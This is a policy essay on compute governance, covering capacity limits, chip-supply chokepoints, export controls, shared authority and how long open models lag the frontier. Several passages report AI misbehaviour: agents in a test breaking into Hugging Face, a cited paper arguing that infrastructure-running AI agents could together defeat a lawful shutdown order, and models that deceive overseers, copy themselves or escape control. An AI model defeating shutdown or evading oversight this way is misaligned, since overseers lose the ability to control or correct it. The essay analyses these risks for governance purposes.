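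Officials could instead limit total capacity. A provider might report how many chips run each powerful model, or how many tokens its largest customers use, without revealing what anyone wrote. This could prevent an unknown company from running a million agents, but it would not have caught 1,200, and a customer could avoid the limit by dividing its work among many accounts. A limit low enough to catch these cases would also restrict many ordinary businesses.

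A law could also require providers to be able to shut down a model or an account within a fixed time, and to practise doing so. The large providers already have procedures for suspending customers and retiring models, although Ansari finds that these vary. This duty wouldn't require anyone to read customers' conversations in advance. But a shutdown can help only after somebody notices the problem, and the attack on Hugging Face went on for days.

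Much closer monitoring would be easier to justify for a developer's own agents. The agents in the July incident were taking a test, so their messages were not private conversations with customers. A law could require developers to monitor all the actions and reasoning of agents in such tests while protecting customers' ordinary use of the same models. It would need separate rules for employees, whose work may also appear in the records.

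None of these duties would cover an open-weight model that someone runs at home, because no provider is involved. Ansari would turn to hardware oversight in such cases. A chip registry might be enough for a model that needs a datacenter, but officials would have to track consumer devices to oversee one that runs on a gaming computer. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude such devices from oversight.

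## Who gains power when compute is the point of control?

Regulators can leave home computers alone because a few companies make and own most of the world's powerful AI hardware. This concentration also gives power to those companies and to any government that can tell them what to do. The United States has already used its position to raise money and reward allies, which does little to prevent a catastrophe.

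### Who supplies AI computing power

The table shows the largest suppliers at each stage and the governments best placed to control them. The United States appears in every row because its foreign direct product rule also reaches ASML and TSMC.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Share | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, United States |
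| Foundries | TSMC | 75% | Taiwan, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% | United States |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 61% | United States |

ASML is still the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, Gizmodo reports. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung has 6 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has 5 percent. These figures cover every kind of chip that foundries make for other companies, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

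Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Officials could not reach the whole market through Nvidia alone, but they could reach much of the remainder through the other two companies, which are also American.

Epoch AI found that the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic got almost all their computing power from such companies, and Chinese owners held just over 5 percent of AI compute.

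Cloud services look more competitive. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, and many smaller companies share the rest. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The cloud market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H), which measures concentration, is about 1,350. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If companies are grouped by country, H is at least 5,476, because American companies together hold at least 74 percent of the market. Customers can choose among many providers, but most of those providers answer to the US government.

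### Information and denial

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments exploit hubs in economic networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the ones that already have the most users. A government with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use it, can collect information from the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

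Their two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American intelligence spied on communications where undersea cables come ashore, and the first Trump administration, acting alone, used SWIFT to reimpose a financial blockade on Iran.

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) applies the theory to cloud computing, where the owner of a datacenter can matter more than its location. The US Cloud Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data that an American company holds abroad, and experts think a Chinese intelligence law has similar effects. Either government could also order its companies to stop serving a foreign customer. Such a cut-off could last much longer than the accidental failure at an Amazon datacenter in Virginia that briefly shut down banking apps, warehouses and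 security cameras in the eastern United States in December 2021.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 datacenter projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. It notes that the US government could use these operators to regulate chips that have already left the country. That would help a regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run abroad, but the host country might have no say in how the regulator used this power.

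Compute oversight relies on both of Farrell and Newman's effects. Officials use a register of training runs to gather information, and an export licence or a lock on a chip to deny access to computing power. Better privacy technology limits only the information they gather, so a system can protect privacy well and still give its controllers enormous power. Buterin's weekly signatures, for example, would reveal nothing about anyone's work, but withholding them would halt every chip that needed them.

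### Countries with and without AI compute

Most countries have little computing power to bargain with. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), separate three questions that politicians often treat as one: how much AI compute is in a country, which country's companies own the datacenters, and which country's companies supply the chips. They surveyed nine cloud companies that together hold about 70 percent of the world market.

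ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies surveyed had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected datacenters. Of these, 132 had AI chips, in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and nine had chips suitable only for inference. The other 160 or so countries had none in the survey. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

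*Compute North vs. Compute South* calls these three groups the Compute North, the Compute South and the Compute Desert. A government in the North can set conditions for developers who train models on its territory. One in the South can regulate how companies run finished models there, but a government in the Desert has no local AI hardware to inspect or shut down. If the world came to rely on compute oversight, most governments would therefore depend on inspectors from other countries.

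Europe does well on the first of the three questions. EU countries had 27 regions with AI chips, against 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Europe does much worse on ownership. In an earlier count from the same research, American companies ran 87 AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so roughly 60 were outside the United States. Nvidia supplied most of the chips, wherever they were.

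The survey counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred processors counts the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out small local providers and the private clusters of some AI developers. It is good evidence of which countries have almost no computing power, but not of how far ahead the leaders are.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

A government can benefit from a chokepoint without closing it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position for a bargaining advantage, and a credible threat of closure is often enough to gain that advantage.

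The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have turned American control of chips into a ranking of the world's countries. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland, got a national allowance through 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the 2026 rental limit also uses. That is about 50,000 H100s:

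790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and companies that met American security standards could exceed it.

The rule partly addressed safety, because it also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the national allowance would have done little to prevent reckless development, since 50,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about 58 days. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, which had no national cap, so a careful developer in Poland would have faced a limit that did not apply to a careless one in Germany.

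In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, complaining that the tiers insulted dozens of friendly countries. It then negotiated with governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates won American support for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to finance datacenters at least as large in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

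A month later the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supplies of chips and the minerals that go into them. It resembles what *Digital Disintegration* calls a techno-bloc, a coalition that coordinates control of important AI inputs and excludes outsiders. Members of such a bloc can agree on safety rules more easily than the whole world can, but the countries they exclude have less reason to accept those rules.

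The clearest case of making money from the controls came in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. For the H200, the government instead used the 25 percent tariff, which was formally a tax on imports.

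If that tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026, it raised $600 million, more than three times BIS's entire 2025 budget. Officials may have had good reasons to approve these sales, but a government that earns money from each approval is badly placed to judge whether the sale is safe.

### The people who write the rules

These cases support the objection that compute oversight replaces the surveillance of many people with their dependence on a few. In *d/acc*, Buterin adds that a government's safety rules by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. An army could use a model that would subject a private company to the Act's strictest duties, and the public might never know.

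Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of risk. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. When everyone relies on one authority, its mistakes affect everyone. He also criticises export controls because they rest on the assumption that one's own side is trustworthy and the other side isn't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and would rather limit everyone equally.

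A government could also lose control of its own oversight system. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses a small theoretical model to argue that AI agents helping to run computing infrastructure could together defeat a lawful civilian order to stop a computation, even if each agent stayed within its own permissions. The paper includes no experiment and does not estimate how likely this is.

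### Does oversight add to existing power?

Supporters can reply, largely correctly, that the concentration exists whether or not anyone uses it for safety. The Cloud Act and the first chip controls came before any compute threshold, and the five largest owners increased their share while no government required a licence to train a model. Written rules might also restrain officials who now decide export licences case by case. A statute could list the only grounds for refusing a customer and require the government to publish its reasons.

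The reply that Nvidia was already dominant is weaker for mechanisms that do not exist yet. The US government can stop the next shipment of chips to a foreign datacenter, but it has no general means of switching off the chips already there. An expiring licence built into each chip would create one. Anyone proposing such licences has to justify this new power, and Nvidia's existing dominance does not justify it.

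Oversight could also prolong the concentration. A regulator that depends on three chip designers to enforce its rules has a reason not to want a fourth, and compliance costs are hardest on small cloud companies. Governments could partly avoid this by exempting small suppliers, but customers who wanted to evade the rules could then buy from those suppliers.

### Splitting the authority

Several bodies could share control so that none could act alone. How well this works depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose three independent bodies decide whether chips may keep running, and each has a 10 percent chance of making the wrong decision, through error or because somebody has captured it. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

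3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The table compares three voting rules.

| Approvals needed to keep running | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of wrongly continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 27% |

Buterin's scheme uses the strictest rule, so a single captured body could stop most of the world's new AI hardware. Someone whose greatest fear is uncontrolled superintelligence might accept that. For ordinary decisions, such as whether one cloud customer may start a training run, requiring two approvals out of three seems a better compromise.

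The calculation assumes that the bodies are independent. If one government pays for all three and chooses their leaders, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and both chances could return to 10 percent under any of the rules. The draft treaty at least gives its vetoes to two rivals, the United States and China, which would watch each other closely. But if a limit suited them both, neither would have much reason to protect Indonesia or Brazil from it.

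Authority can also be split by function. One body might hold the register of chips and training runs, while another decides on shutdowns and sees only the records relevant to each case. This would separate Farrell and Newman's two effects between the two bodies. The split would slow officials down in an emergency, so the law might allow a short suspension first and require the second body's approval within a few days.

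### Courts and an international agency

Courts have restrained monitoring of ordinary people, as they did with Sacramento's electricity company, but they offer less protection against misuse of a chip monopoly. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a company that BIS denies a licence has few grounds to sue. The Supreme Court struck down a tax on exports as recently as 1998, but courts act only when someone with a legal interest sues. Nvidia was the obvious company to challenge the 15 percent payment, but it had agreed to pay to get its licences. Foreign customers who lose access may have no standing in an American court.

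A compute law could deal with part of this by giving refused customers, including foreign ones, a right of appeal, and by barring the government from taking payment for a licence. Judges would still tend to defer to officials who cite national security, particularly when the evidence is secret.

An international agency could represent more countries' interests. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others have suggested a conditional safety treaty in which states verify each other's compliance.

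The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes. An AI agreement with similar terms would leave the most powerful systems with the armies that worry Buterin. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb.

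An agency would also have no chips to withhold. It could report that a country had broken the rules, but the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands would still decide whether to cut off supplies. Its main advantage would be in gathering information, because a company in Brazil might rather show its records to international inspectors than to the American government. That could make more countries willing to take part.

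### Attempts to escape

Other governments are trying to become less dependent. Canada's compute strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to stay competitive, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked for the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act to include requirements about who owns and effectively controls a provider.

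The European Commission's president told EU leaders in November 2026 that the Commission also plans seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. Under the Commission's original plan, each would have around 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip had the computing power of two or three H100s, the seven sites together would match 1.4 to 2.1 million H100s. That is less than a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025, and the total has kept growing since.

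The gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies but not on American chips, unless Europe also found another chip supplier. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly finds that the "sovereign" products Nvidia, Microsoft and others sell to foreign governments give customers more control over their data and machines, but often replace one form of dependence with another. Brookings (2026) doubts that full independence is practical, because chokepoints exist in everything from minerals to talent. It recommends that countries identify where they are most exposed, add suppliers and partners, and adopt technical standards that make switching easier.

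Locally owned datacenters would weaken American control more than they would weaken oversight. Washington could no longer give orders to the operators, but European officials could easily inspect a few huge public facilities in Europe. The main drawback for safety is that more governments would have to cooperate before anyone could limit training worldwide.

A second source of advanced chips would weaken the chokepoint much more, because buyers could then avoid the existing suppliers. China is trying hardest to create one, but so far the Chinese foundry SMIC has not gained market share. Its share has stayed at 5 percent since the second quarter of 2025, while TSMC's has risen from 71 to 75 percent. SMIC's sales are still growing quickly, though, because the whole foundry market grew by 36 percent in a year. Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies make the chips may last about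 as long as it takes to develop and install the hardware that a treaty would require.

Countries with two possible suppliers also have more freedom than the original theory of network power implied. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the datacenters of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. Countries that imported more from the United States or China tended to host more of that power's cloud infrastructure, but those with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host any of its infrastructure. The researchers think this reflects the host governments' own choices more than pressure from Washington or Beijing, although a correlation can't establish that.

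American policy can therefore speed up the loss of America's own advantage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns smaller countries that they may get to use a scarce mineral or a large market as leverage only once, because AI providers will then look for alternatives. The same applies to the United States and its chips. China has already restricted imports of chips that the United States was willing to sell, and each new American tariff or trade demand gives other buyers a reason to buy worse chips elsewhere.

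## Can compute controls buy enough time for defences to mature?

Better algorithms, public model weights and new chip suppliers all weaken compute controls over time. Some supporters accept this and defend the controls as a temporary measure that delays dangerous capabilities while software companies, hospitals and governments prepare for them. Whether that makes sense depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

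### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what malicious users will soon be able to do, but most of those users cannot do it yet. Against cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and building the best models' abilities into defensive software. Against engineered viruses, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these examples only to show the scale of the work.

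Her idea comes down to two dates:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Limited nonproliferation delays the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Companies already create some of this delay when they keep new models private, because an open equivalent usually appears only months later. Better forecasting helps defences to be ready sooner. Toner praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, since the results give early warning.

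Compute oversight could help with both. Officials can use reports of large training runs to see where new abilities are likely to appear, and limits on chips slow down the developers of open-weight models. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it might need a year or more between major releases instead of six months. On average, a developer's newest model is half a release cycle old, so doubling the cycle from six months to twelve would add about three months to the buffer. The gain would be smaller if a rival released an equally good model in the meantime, and larger if the shortage of chips also made each new model weaker.

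### Societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Compute controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

An attack on a power grid shows the difference between avoidance, defence and remedy. Governments can discourage attackers by agreeing to track and prosecute them across borders, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Defence means the attack fails, for example because the grid's operator has used AI to find and fix the flaws in its software. If the attack succeeds, remedy can limit the damage through measures such as backup generators in hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid.

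Society would have to repeatedly assess new risks, choose and carry out responses, and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this, and they acknowledge that it can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and society may have only months to respond to AI risks.

### What follows compute governance

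Lennart Heim, who co-wrote that paper, also says that controls on compute buy time but will not work forever (*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the GPT-4 era). He hopes that when they stop working, governments and large companies will still have much better models than criminals and will use them for defence.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagines "sentinel AIs" that monitor everything on the internet and stop attacks faster than any human could follow. Heim is less sure what defence would look like, but thinks it might be more manual. He also points out that most people don't want to do terrible things even when they can. According to the programme's summary, both men find the idea of sentinel AIs more terrifying than reassuring. Such systems would also carry out mass surveillance, so a government that wants to avoid watching everyone has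 to be careful about which defences it builds during the delay.

### Delay or lasting denial?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put more weight on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. They compare chips to uranium and propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, companies would protect the weights of their best models from theft, and technical safeguards would detect and block malicious use. (Their plan for rivalry between major powers is a separate one, based on the threat of sabotage.)

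Toner reads this as a plan to deny access indefinitely, and objects that it would become more intrusive and less effective as the same capability became cheaper to build. She doesn't reject the three controls. She finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation want something closer to her own position, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone openly releases a new capability.

The disagreement matters most for dangers that no defence can adequately counter. Once developers patch a flaw in a web browser and users install the patch, the flaw is gone. But if an attack remained much cheaper than every defence against it, a buffer would only postpone the harm, and lasting denial would justify greater sacrifices. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted attacks are like that.

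### How long is the buffer?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It scored models with an index that combines many benchmarks, and recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results to account for uncertainty. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring its main score to be higher would make the average lag six months.

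Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of open and closed models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It had them attempt 70 short tasks, five times each, and simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

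| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking ability. The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post. Most of these estimates put the lag at four to ten months, but their methods differ too much to show whether it grew between July and October.

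A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the leading models are than those behind them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Cost is a weak barrier for anyone who wants to use an open model. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

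People using an open model that needs a datacenter still depend on somebody else's chips, but that dependence ends when an equally capable model fits on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. The finding is old for this field, but it suggests that once a frontier company has released a capability, limits on datacenter chips can delay its spread by about a year at most. In the podcast, Wiblin worried about people *training* dangerous models at home, which is a decade or two away according to the programme's summary, but someone who wants to misuse a model only needs to run one.

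### What defenders did with seven months

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. If open models trail by six or seven months, they would have matched Mythos in October or November. The project's results up to early November are therefore a fair test of how much defenders can do with that much time.

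Anthropic's models have found many more flaws in open-source software than are known to have been patched. By 2 November, they had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched (Anthropic, 2026).

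VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own total of 629 is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck relied on the ledger's status labels. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4 and 12 percent of the flaws reported to them.

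VulnCheck's comparison over time is worrying, although the company sells data on software flaws and so has some interest in a dramatic story. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed in its ledger rose by only 15. Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches, so the true pace of fixes was probably faster. But to clear 4,866 reports in six months, maintainers would have to deal with about 27 a day.

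Some of those reports are not worth acting on. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but somebody still has to read each report to find the serious ones.

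The ledger also omits the fixes companies make to their own products, which may be where Glasswing has helped most. Anthropic wrote in May that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies can assign engineers to this work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

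Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Extra months gained through chip controls would help only if someone used them to pay for reviewers and maintainers, which the controls themselves can't do.

Even after a patch is released, there is a gap until people install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It succeeded against six releases, at about $1,000 each. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts the time before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops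 to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change starts in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Maintainers who are already behind will have less time for each flaw.

Another weakness of early access is that somebody has to choose who gets it. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* says American companies give their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations and cannot know in advance who will be attacked. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Rules that slow the release of open models would lengthen the buffer but would also deprive defenders outside the approved group of a useful tool. A critic quoted in the article still thinks attackers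 gain more from open models, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

### DNA screening

The biological defence most like a compute control is screening by companies that make synthetic DNA, which check orders against known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones. Like compute controls, screening works at a chokepoint, but one much closer to the harm. It stops a dangerous order whether the customer learned what to ask for from a frontier model, an open model or a textbook, so it doesn't weaken as AI training gets cheaper.

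By screening orders, one supplier can also protect against misuse by all its customers, whereas software security depends on thousands of projects. But the supplier has to examine what customers order, which is more intrusive than counting their chips, and a customer can look for another supplier that doesn't screen. Checking orders against a list of known pathogens may also miss a new one. The screening policy Toner cites was part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which has been rescinded, so this kind of protection can disappear as suddenly as a compute threshold.

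The buffer for biology may already have run out in one respect. Toner cites the safety report for Deep Research, a tool from early 2025, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Deep Research used a version of o3. In January 2026, Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index (148 against 147). The index does not measure biological skill, and making a pathogen takes materials and laboratory experience that no model can supply. But if biological skill advanced together with general ability, governments had about eleven months to prepare, and new vaccines usually take much longer.

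### The case for resilience first

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such short delays are a reason to invest in resilience first. They say uranium gave nuclear inspectors a physical bottleneck that was hard to get around, but AI has no equivalent because the core techniques are widely known and adversaries can match the frontier within months. They call American chip export controls a "modest" intervention and accept that reasonable people disagree about them, but they don't expect the controls to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

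Critics describe nonproliferation as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if governments had relied on it and neglected other defences. With many separate defences, the failure of one does less harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect enforcement to escalate. A government determined to keep a capability from the public would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to closed ones. It would have to license new models and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. They compare the measures to the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials eventually abandoned. Encryption now protects online banking. Bank reporting rules, which began with a high cash threshold,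 support their worry, although inflation and fear of fines caused much of the growth in reporting.

Software security is their main evidence that society can adapt without such powers. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major shopping sites. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released patches faster, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far better than any unaided human have been free for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them.

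Glasswing complicates this account because it gave defenders better tools, as Kapoor and Narayanan would want, but the fixes still came slowly. They would probably answer that governments have not yet paid for the rest of the work. They do say that schools, hospitals and small public agencies are poorly defended, and that protecting them will take investment and planning. This hasn't happened, they say, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

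But the same slowness is an argument for delay. If maintainers need a year to fix the problems they already know about, an extra three months is valuable, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access might help in the short run. The two approaches conflict mainly when they compete for money and political attention, or when a government treats the delay as a solution.

### Where adaptation may fail

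Toner limits her argument in two ways. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also excludes AI takeover. People have long dealt with new tools falling into the wrong hands, but never with machines smarter than they are, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

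Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions leave more and more important decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval for certain decisions, and an authority that could remove a harmful system from its role. These measures might work while people can still understand and overrule the system, but they offer much less protection against one that can deceive its overseers or copy itself to other machines.

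This danger may also leave defenders no buffer. With misuse, they have time to prepare between the frontier company developing a capability and the public getting it, but a frontier model could escape its developer's control on the day it first becomes able to, before any defender has studied it. Toner's second method, earlier warning, still helps here, but delaying open-weight models does not. The only delay that would help is slowing the frontier itself, and she considers controls on large clusters much more promising for that.

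### Keeping a temporary measure temporary

Bernardi and colleagues propose that governments monitor each adaptation and then expand, change or drop it. Governments could treat compute controls the same way. A law might tie a control to a named capability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, and end it once defences reached a stated level.

Officials would need a measure that companies and regulators could not easily manipulate. Anthropic's ledger is a useful model because outsiders could check it and dispute the totals, but its count of fixed flaws was 217 under one definition and 629 under another. Anthropic also warns that users may not have widely installed maintainers' patches. A better condition might be that operators had installed fixes for 90 percent of the serious flaws reported at least six months earlier. An independent body should do the counting, because a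 regulator that loses its powers when defences succeed has a reason to understate progress, and the companies it restricts have a reason to overstate it.

A control should also end if it stops delaying anything. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that this was premature, but open models will eventually make restrictions on any particular capability pointless. Regular tests like AISI's could establish when this happens, but they would have to include open models, which the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews reportedly do not yet cover.

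If a compute restriction expired after two years unless legislators renewed it, officials would have to explain what defenders had achieved in that time and why they needed longer. This would guard against nobody measuring defenders' progress. Expiry dates suit controls against misuse because the benefit of those controls shrinks every year anyway.

A deadline suits limits on superintelligence much less well, because it could pass while the danger was still growing. Pachocki's common limits have an exit condition, but he does not define how well developers must understand AI behaviour before the limits end. Legislators could keep such a limit in force by default but require a public vote on it every year or two, with evidence from researchers who don't work for the companies.

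New capabilities will keep appearing, and each could justify another short restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that these restrictions would add up to a permanent expansion of government power. Requiring separate evidence and a separate vote for each restriction would slow that expansion, but it would also use up some of the time available for defences to mature.
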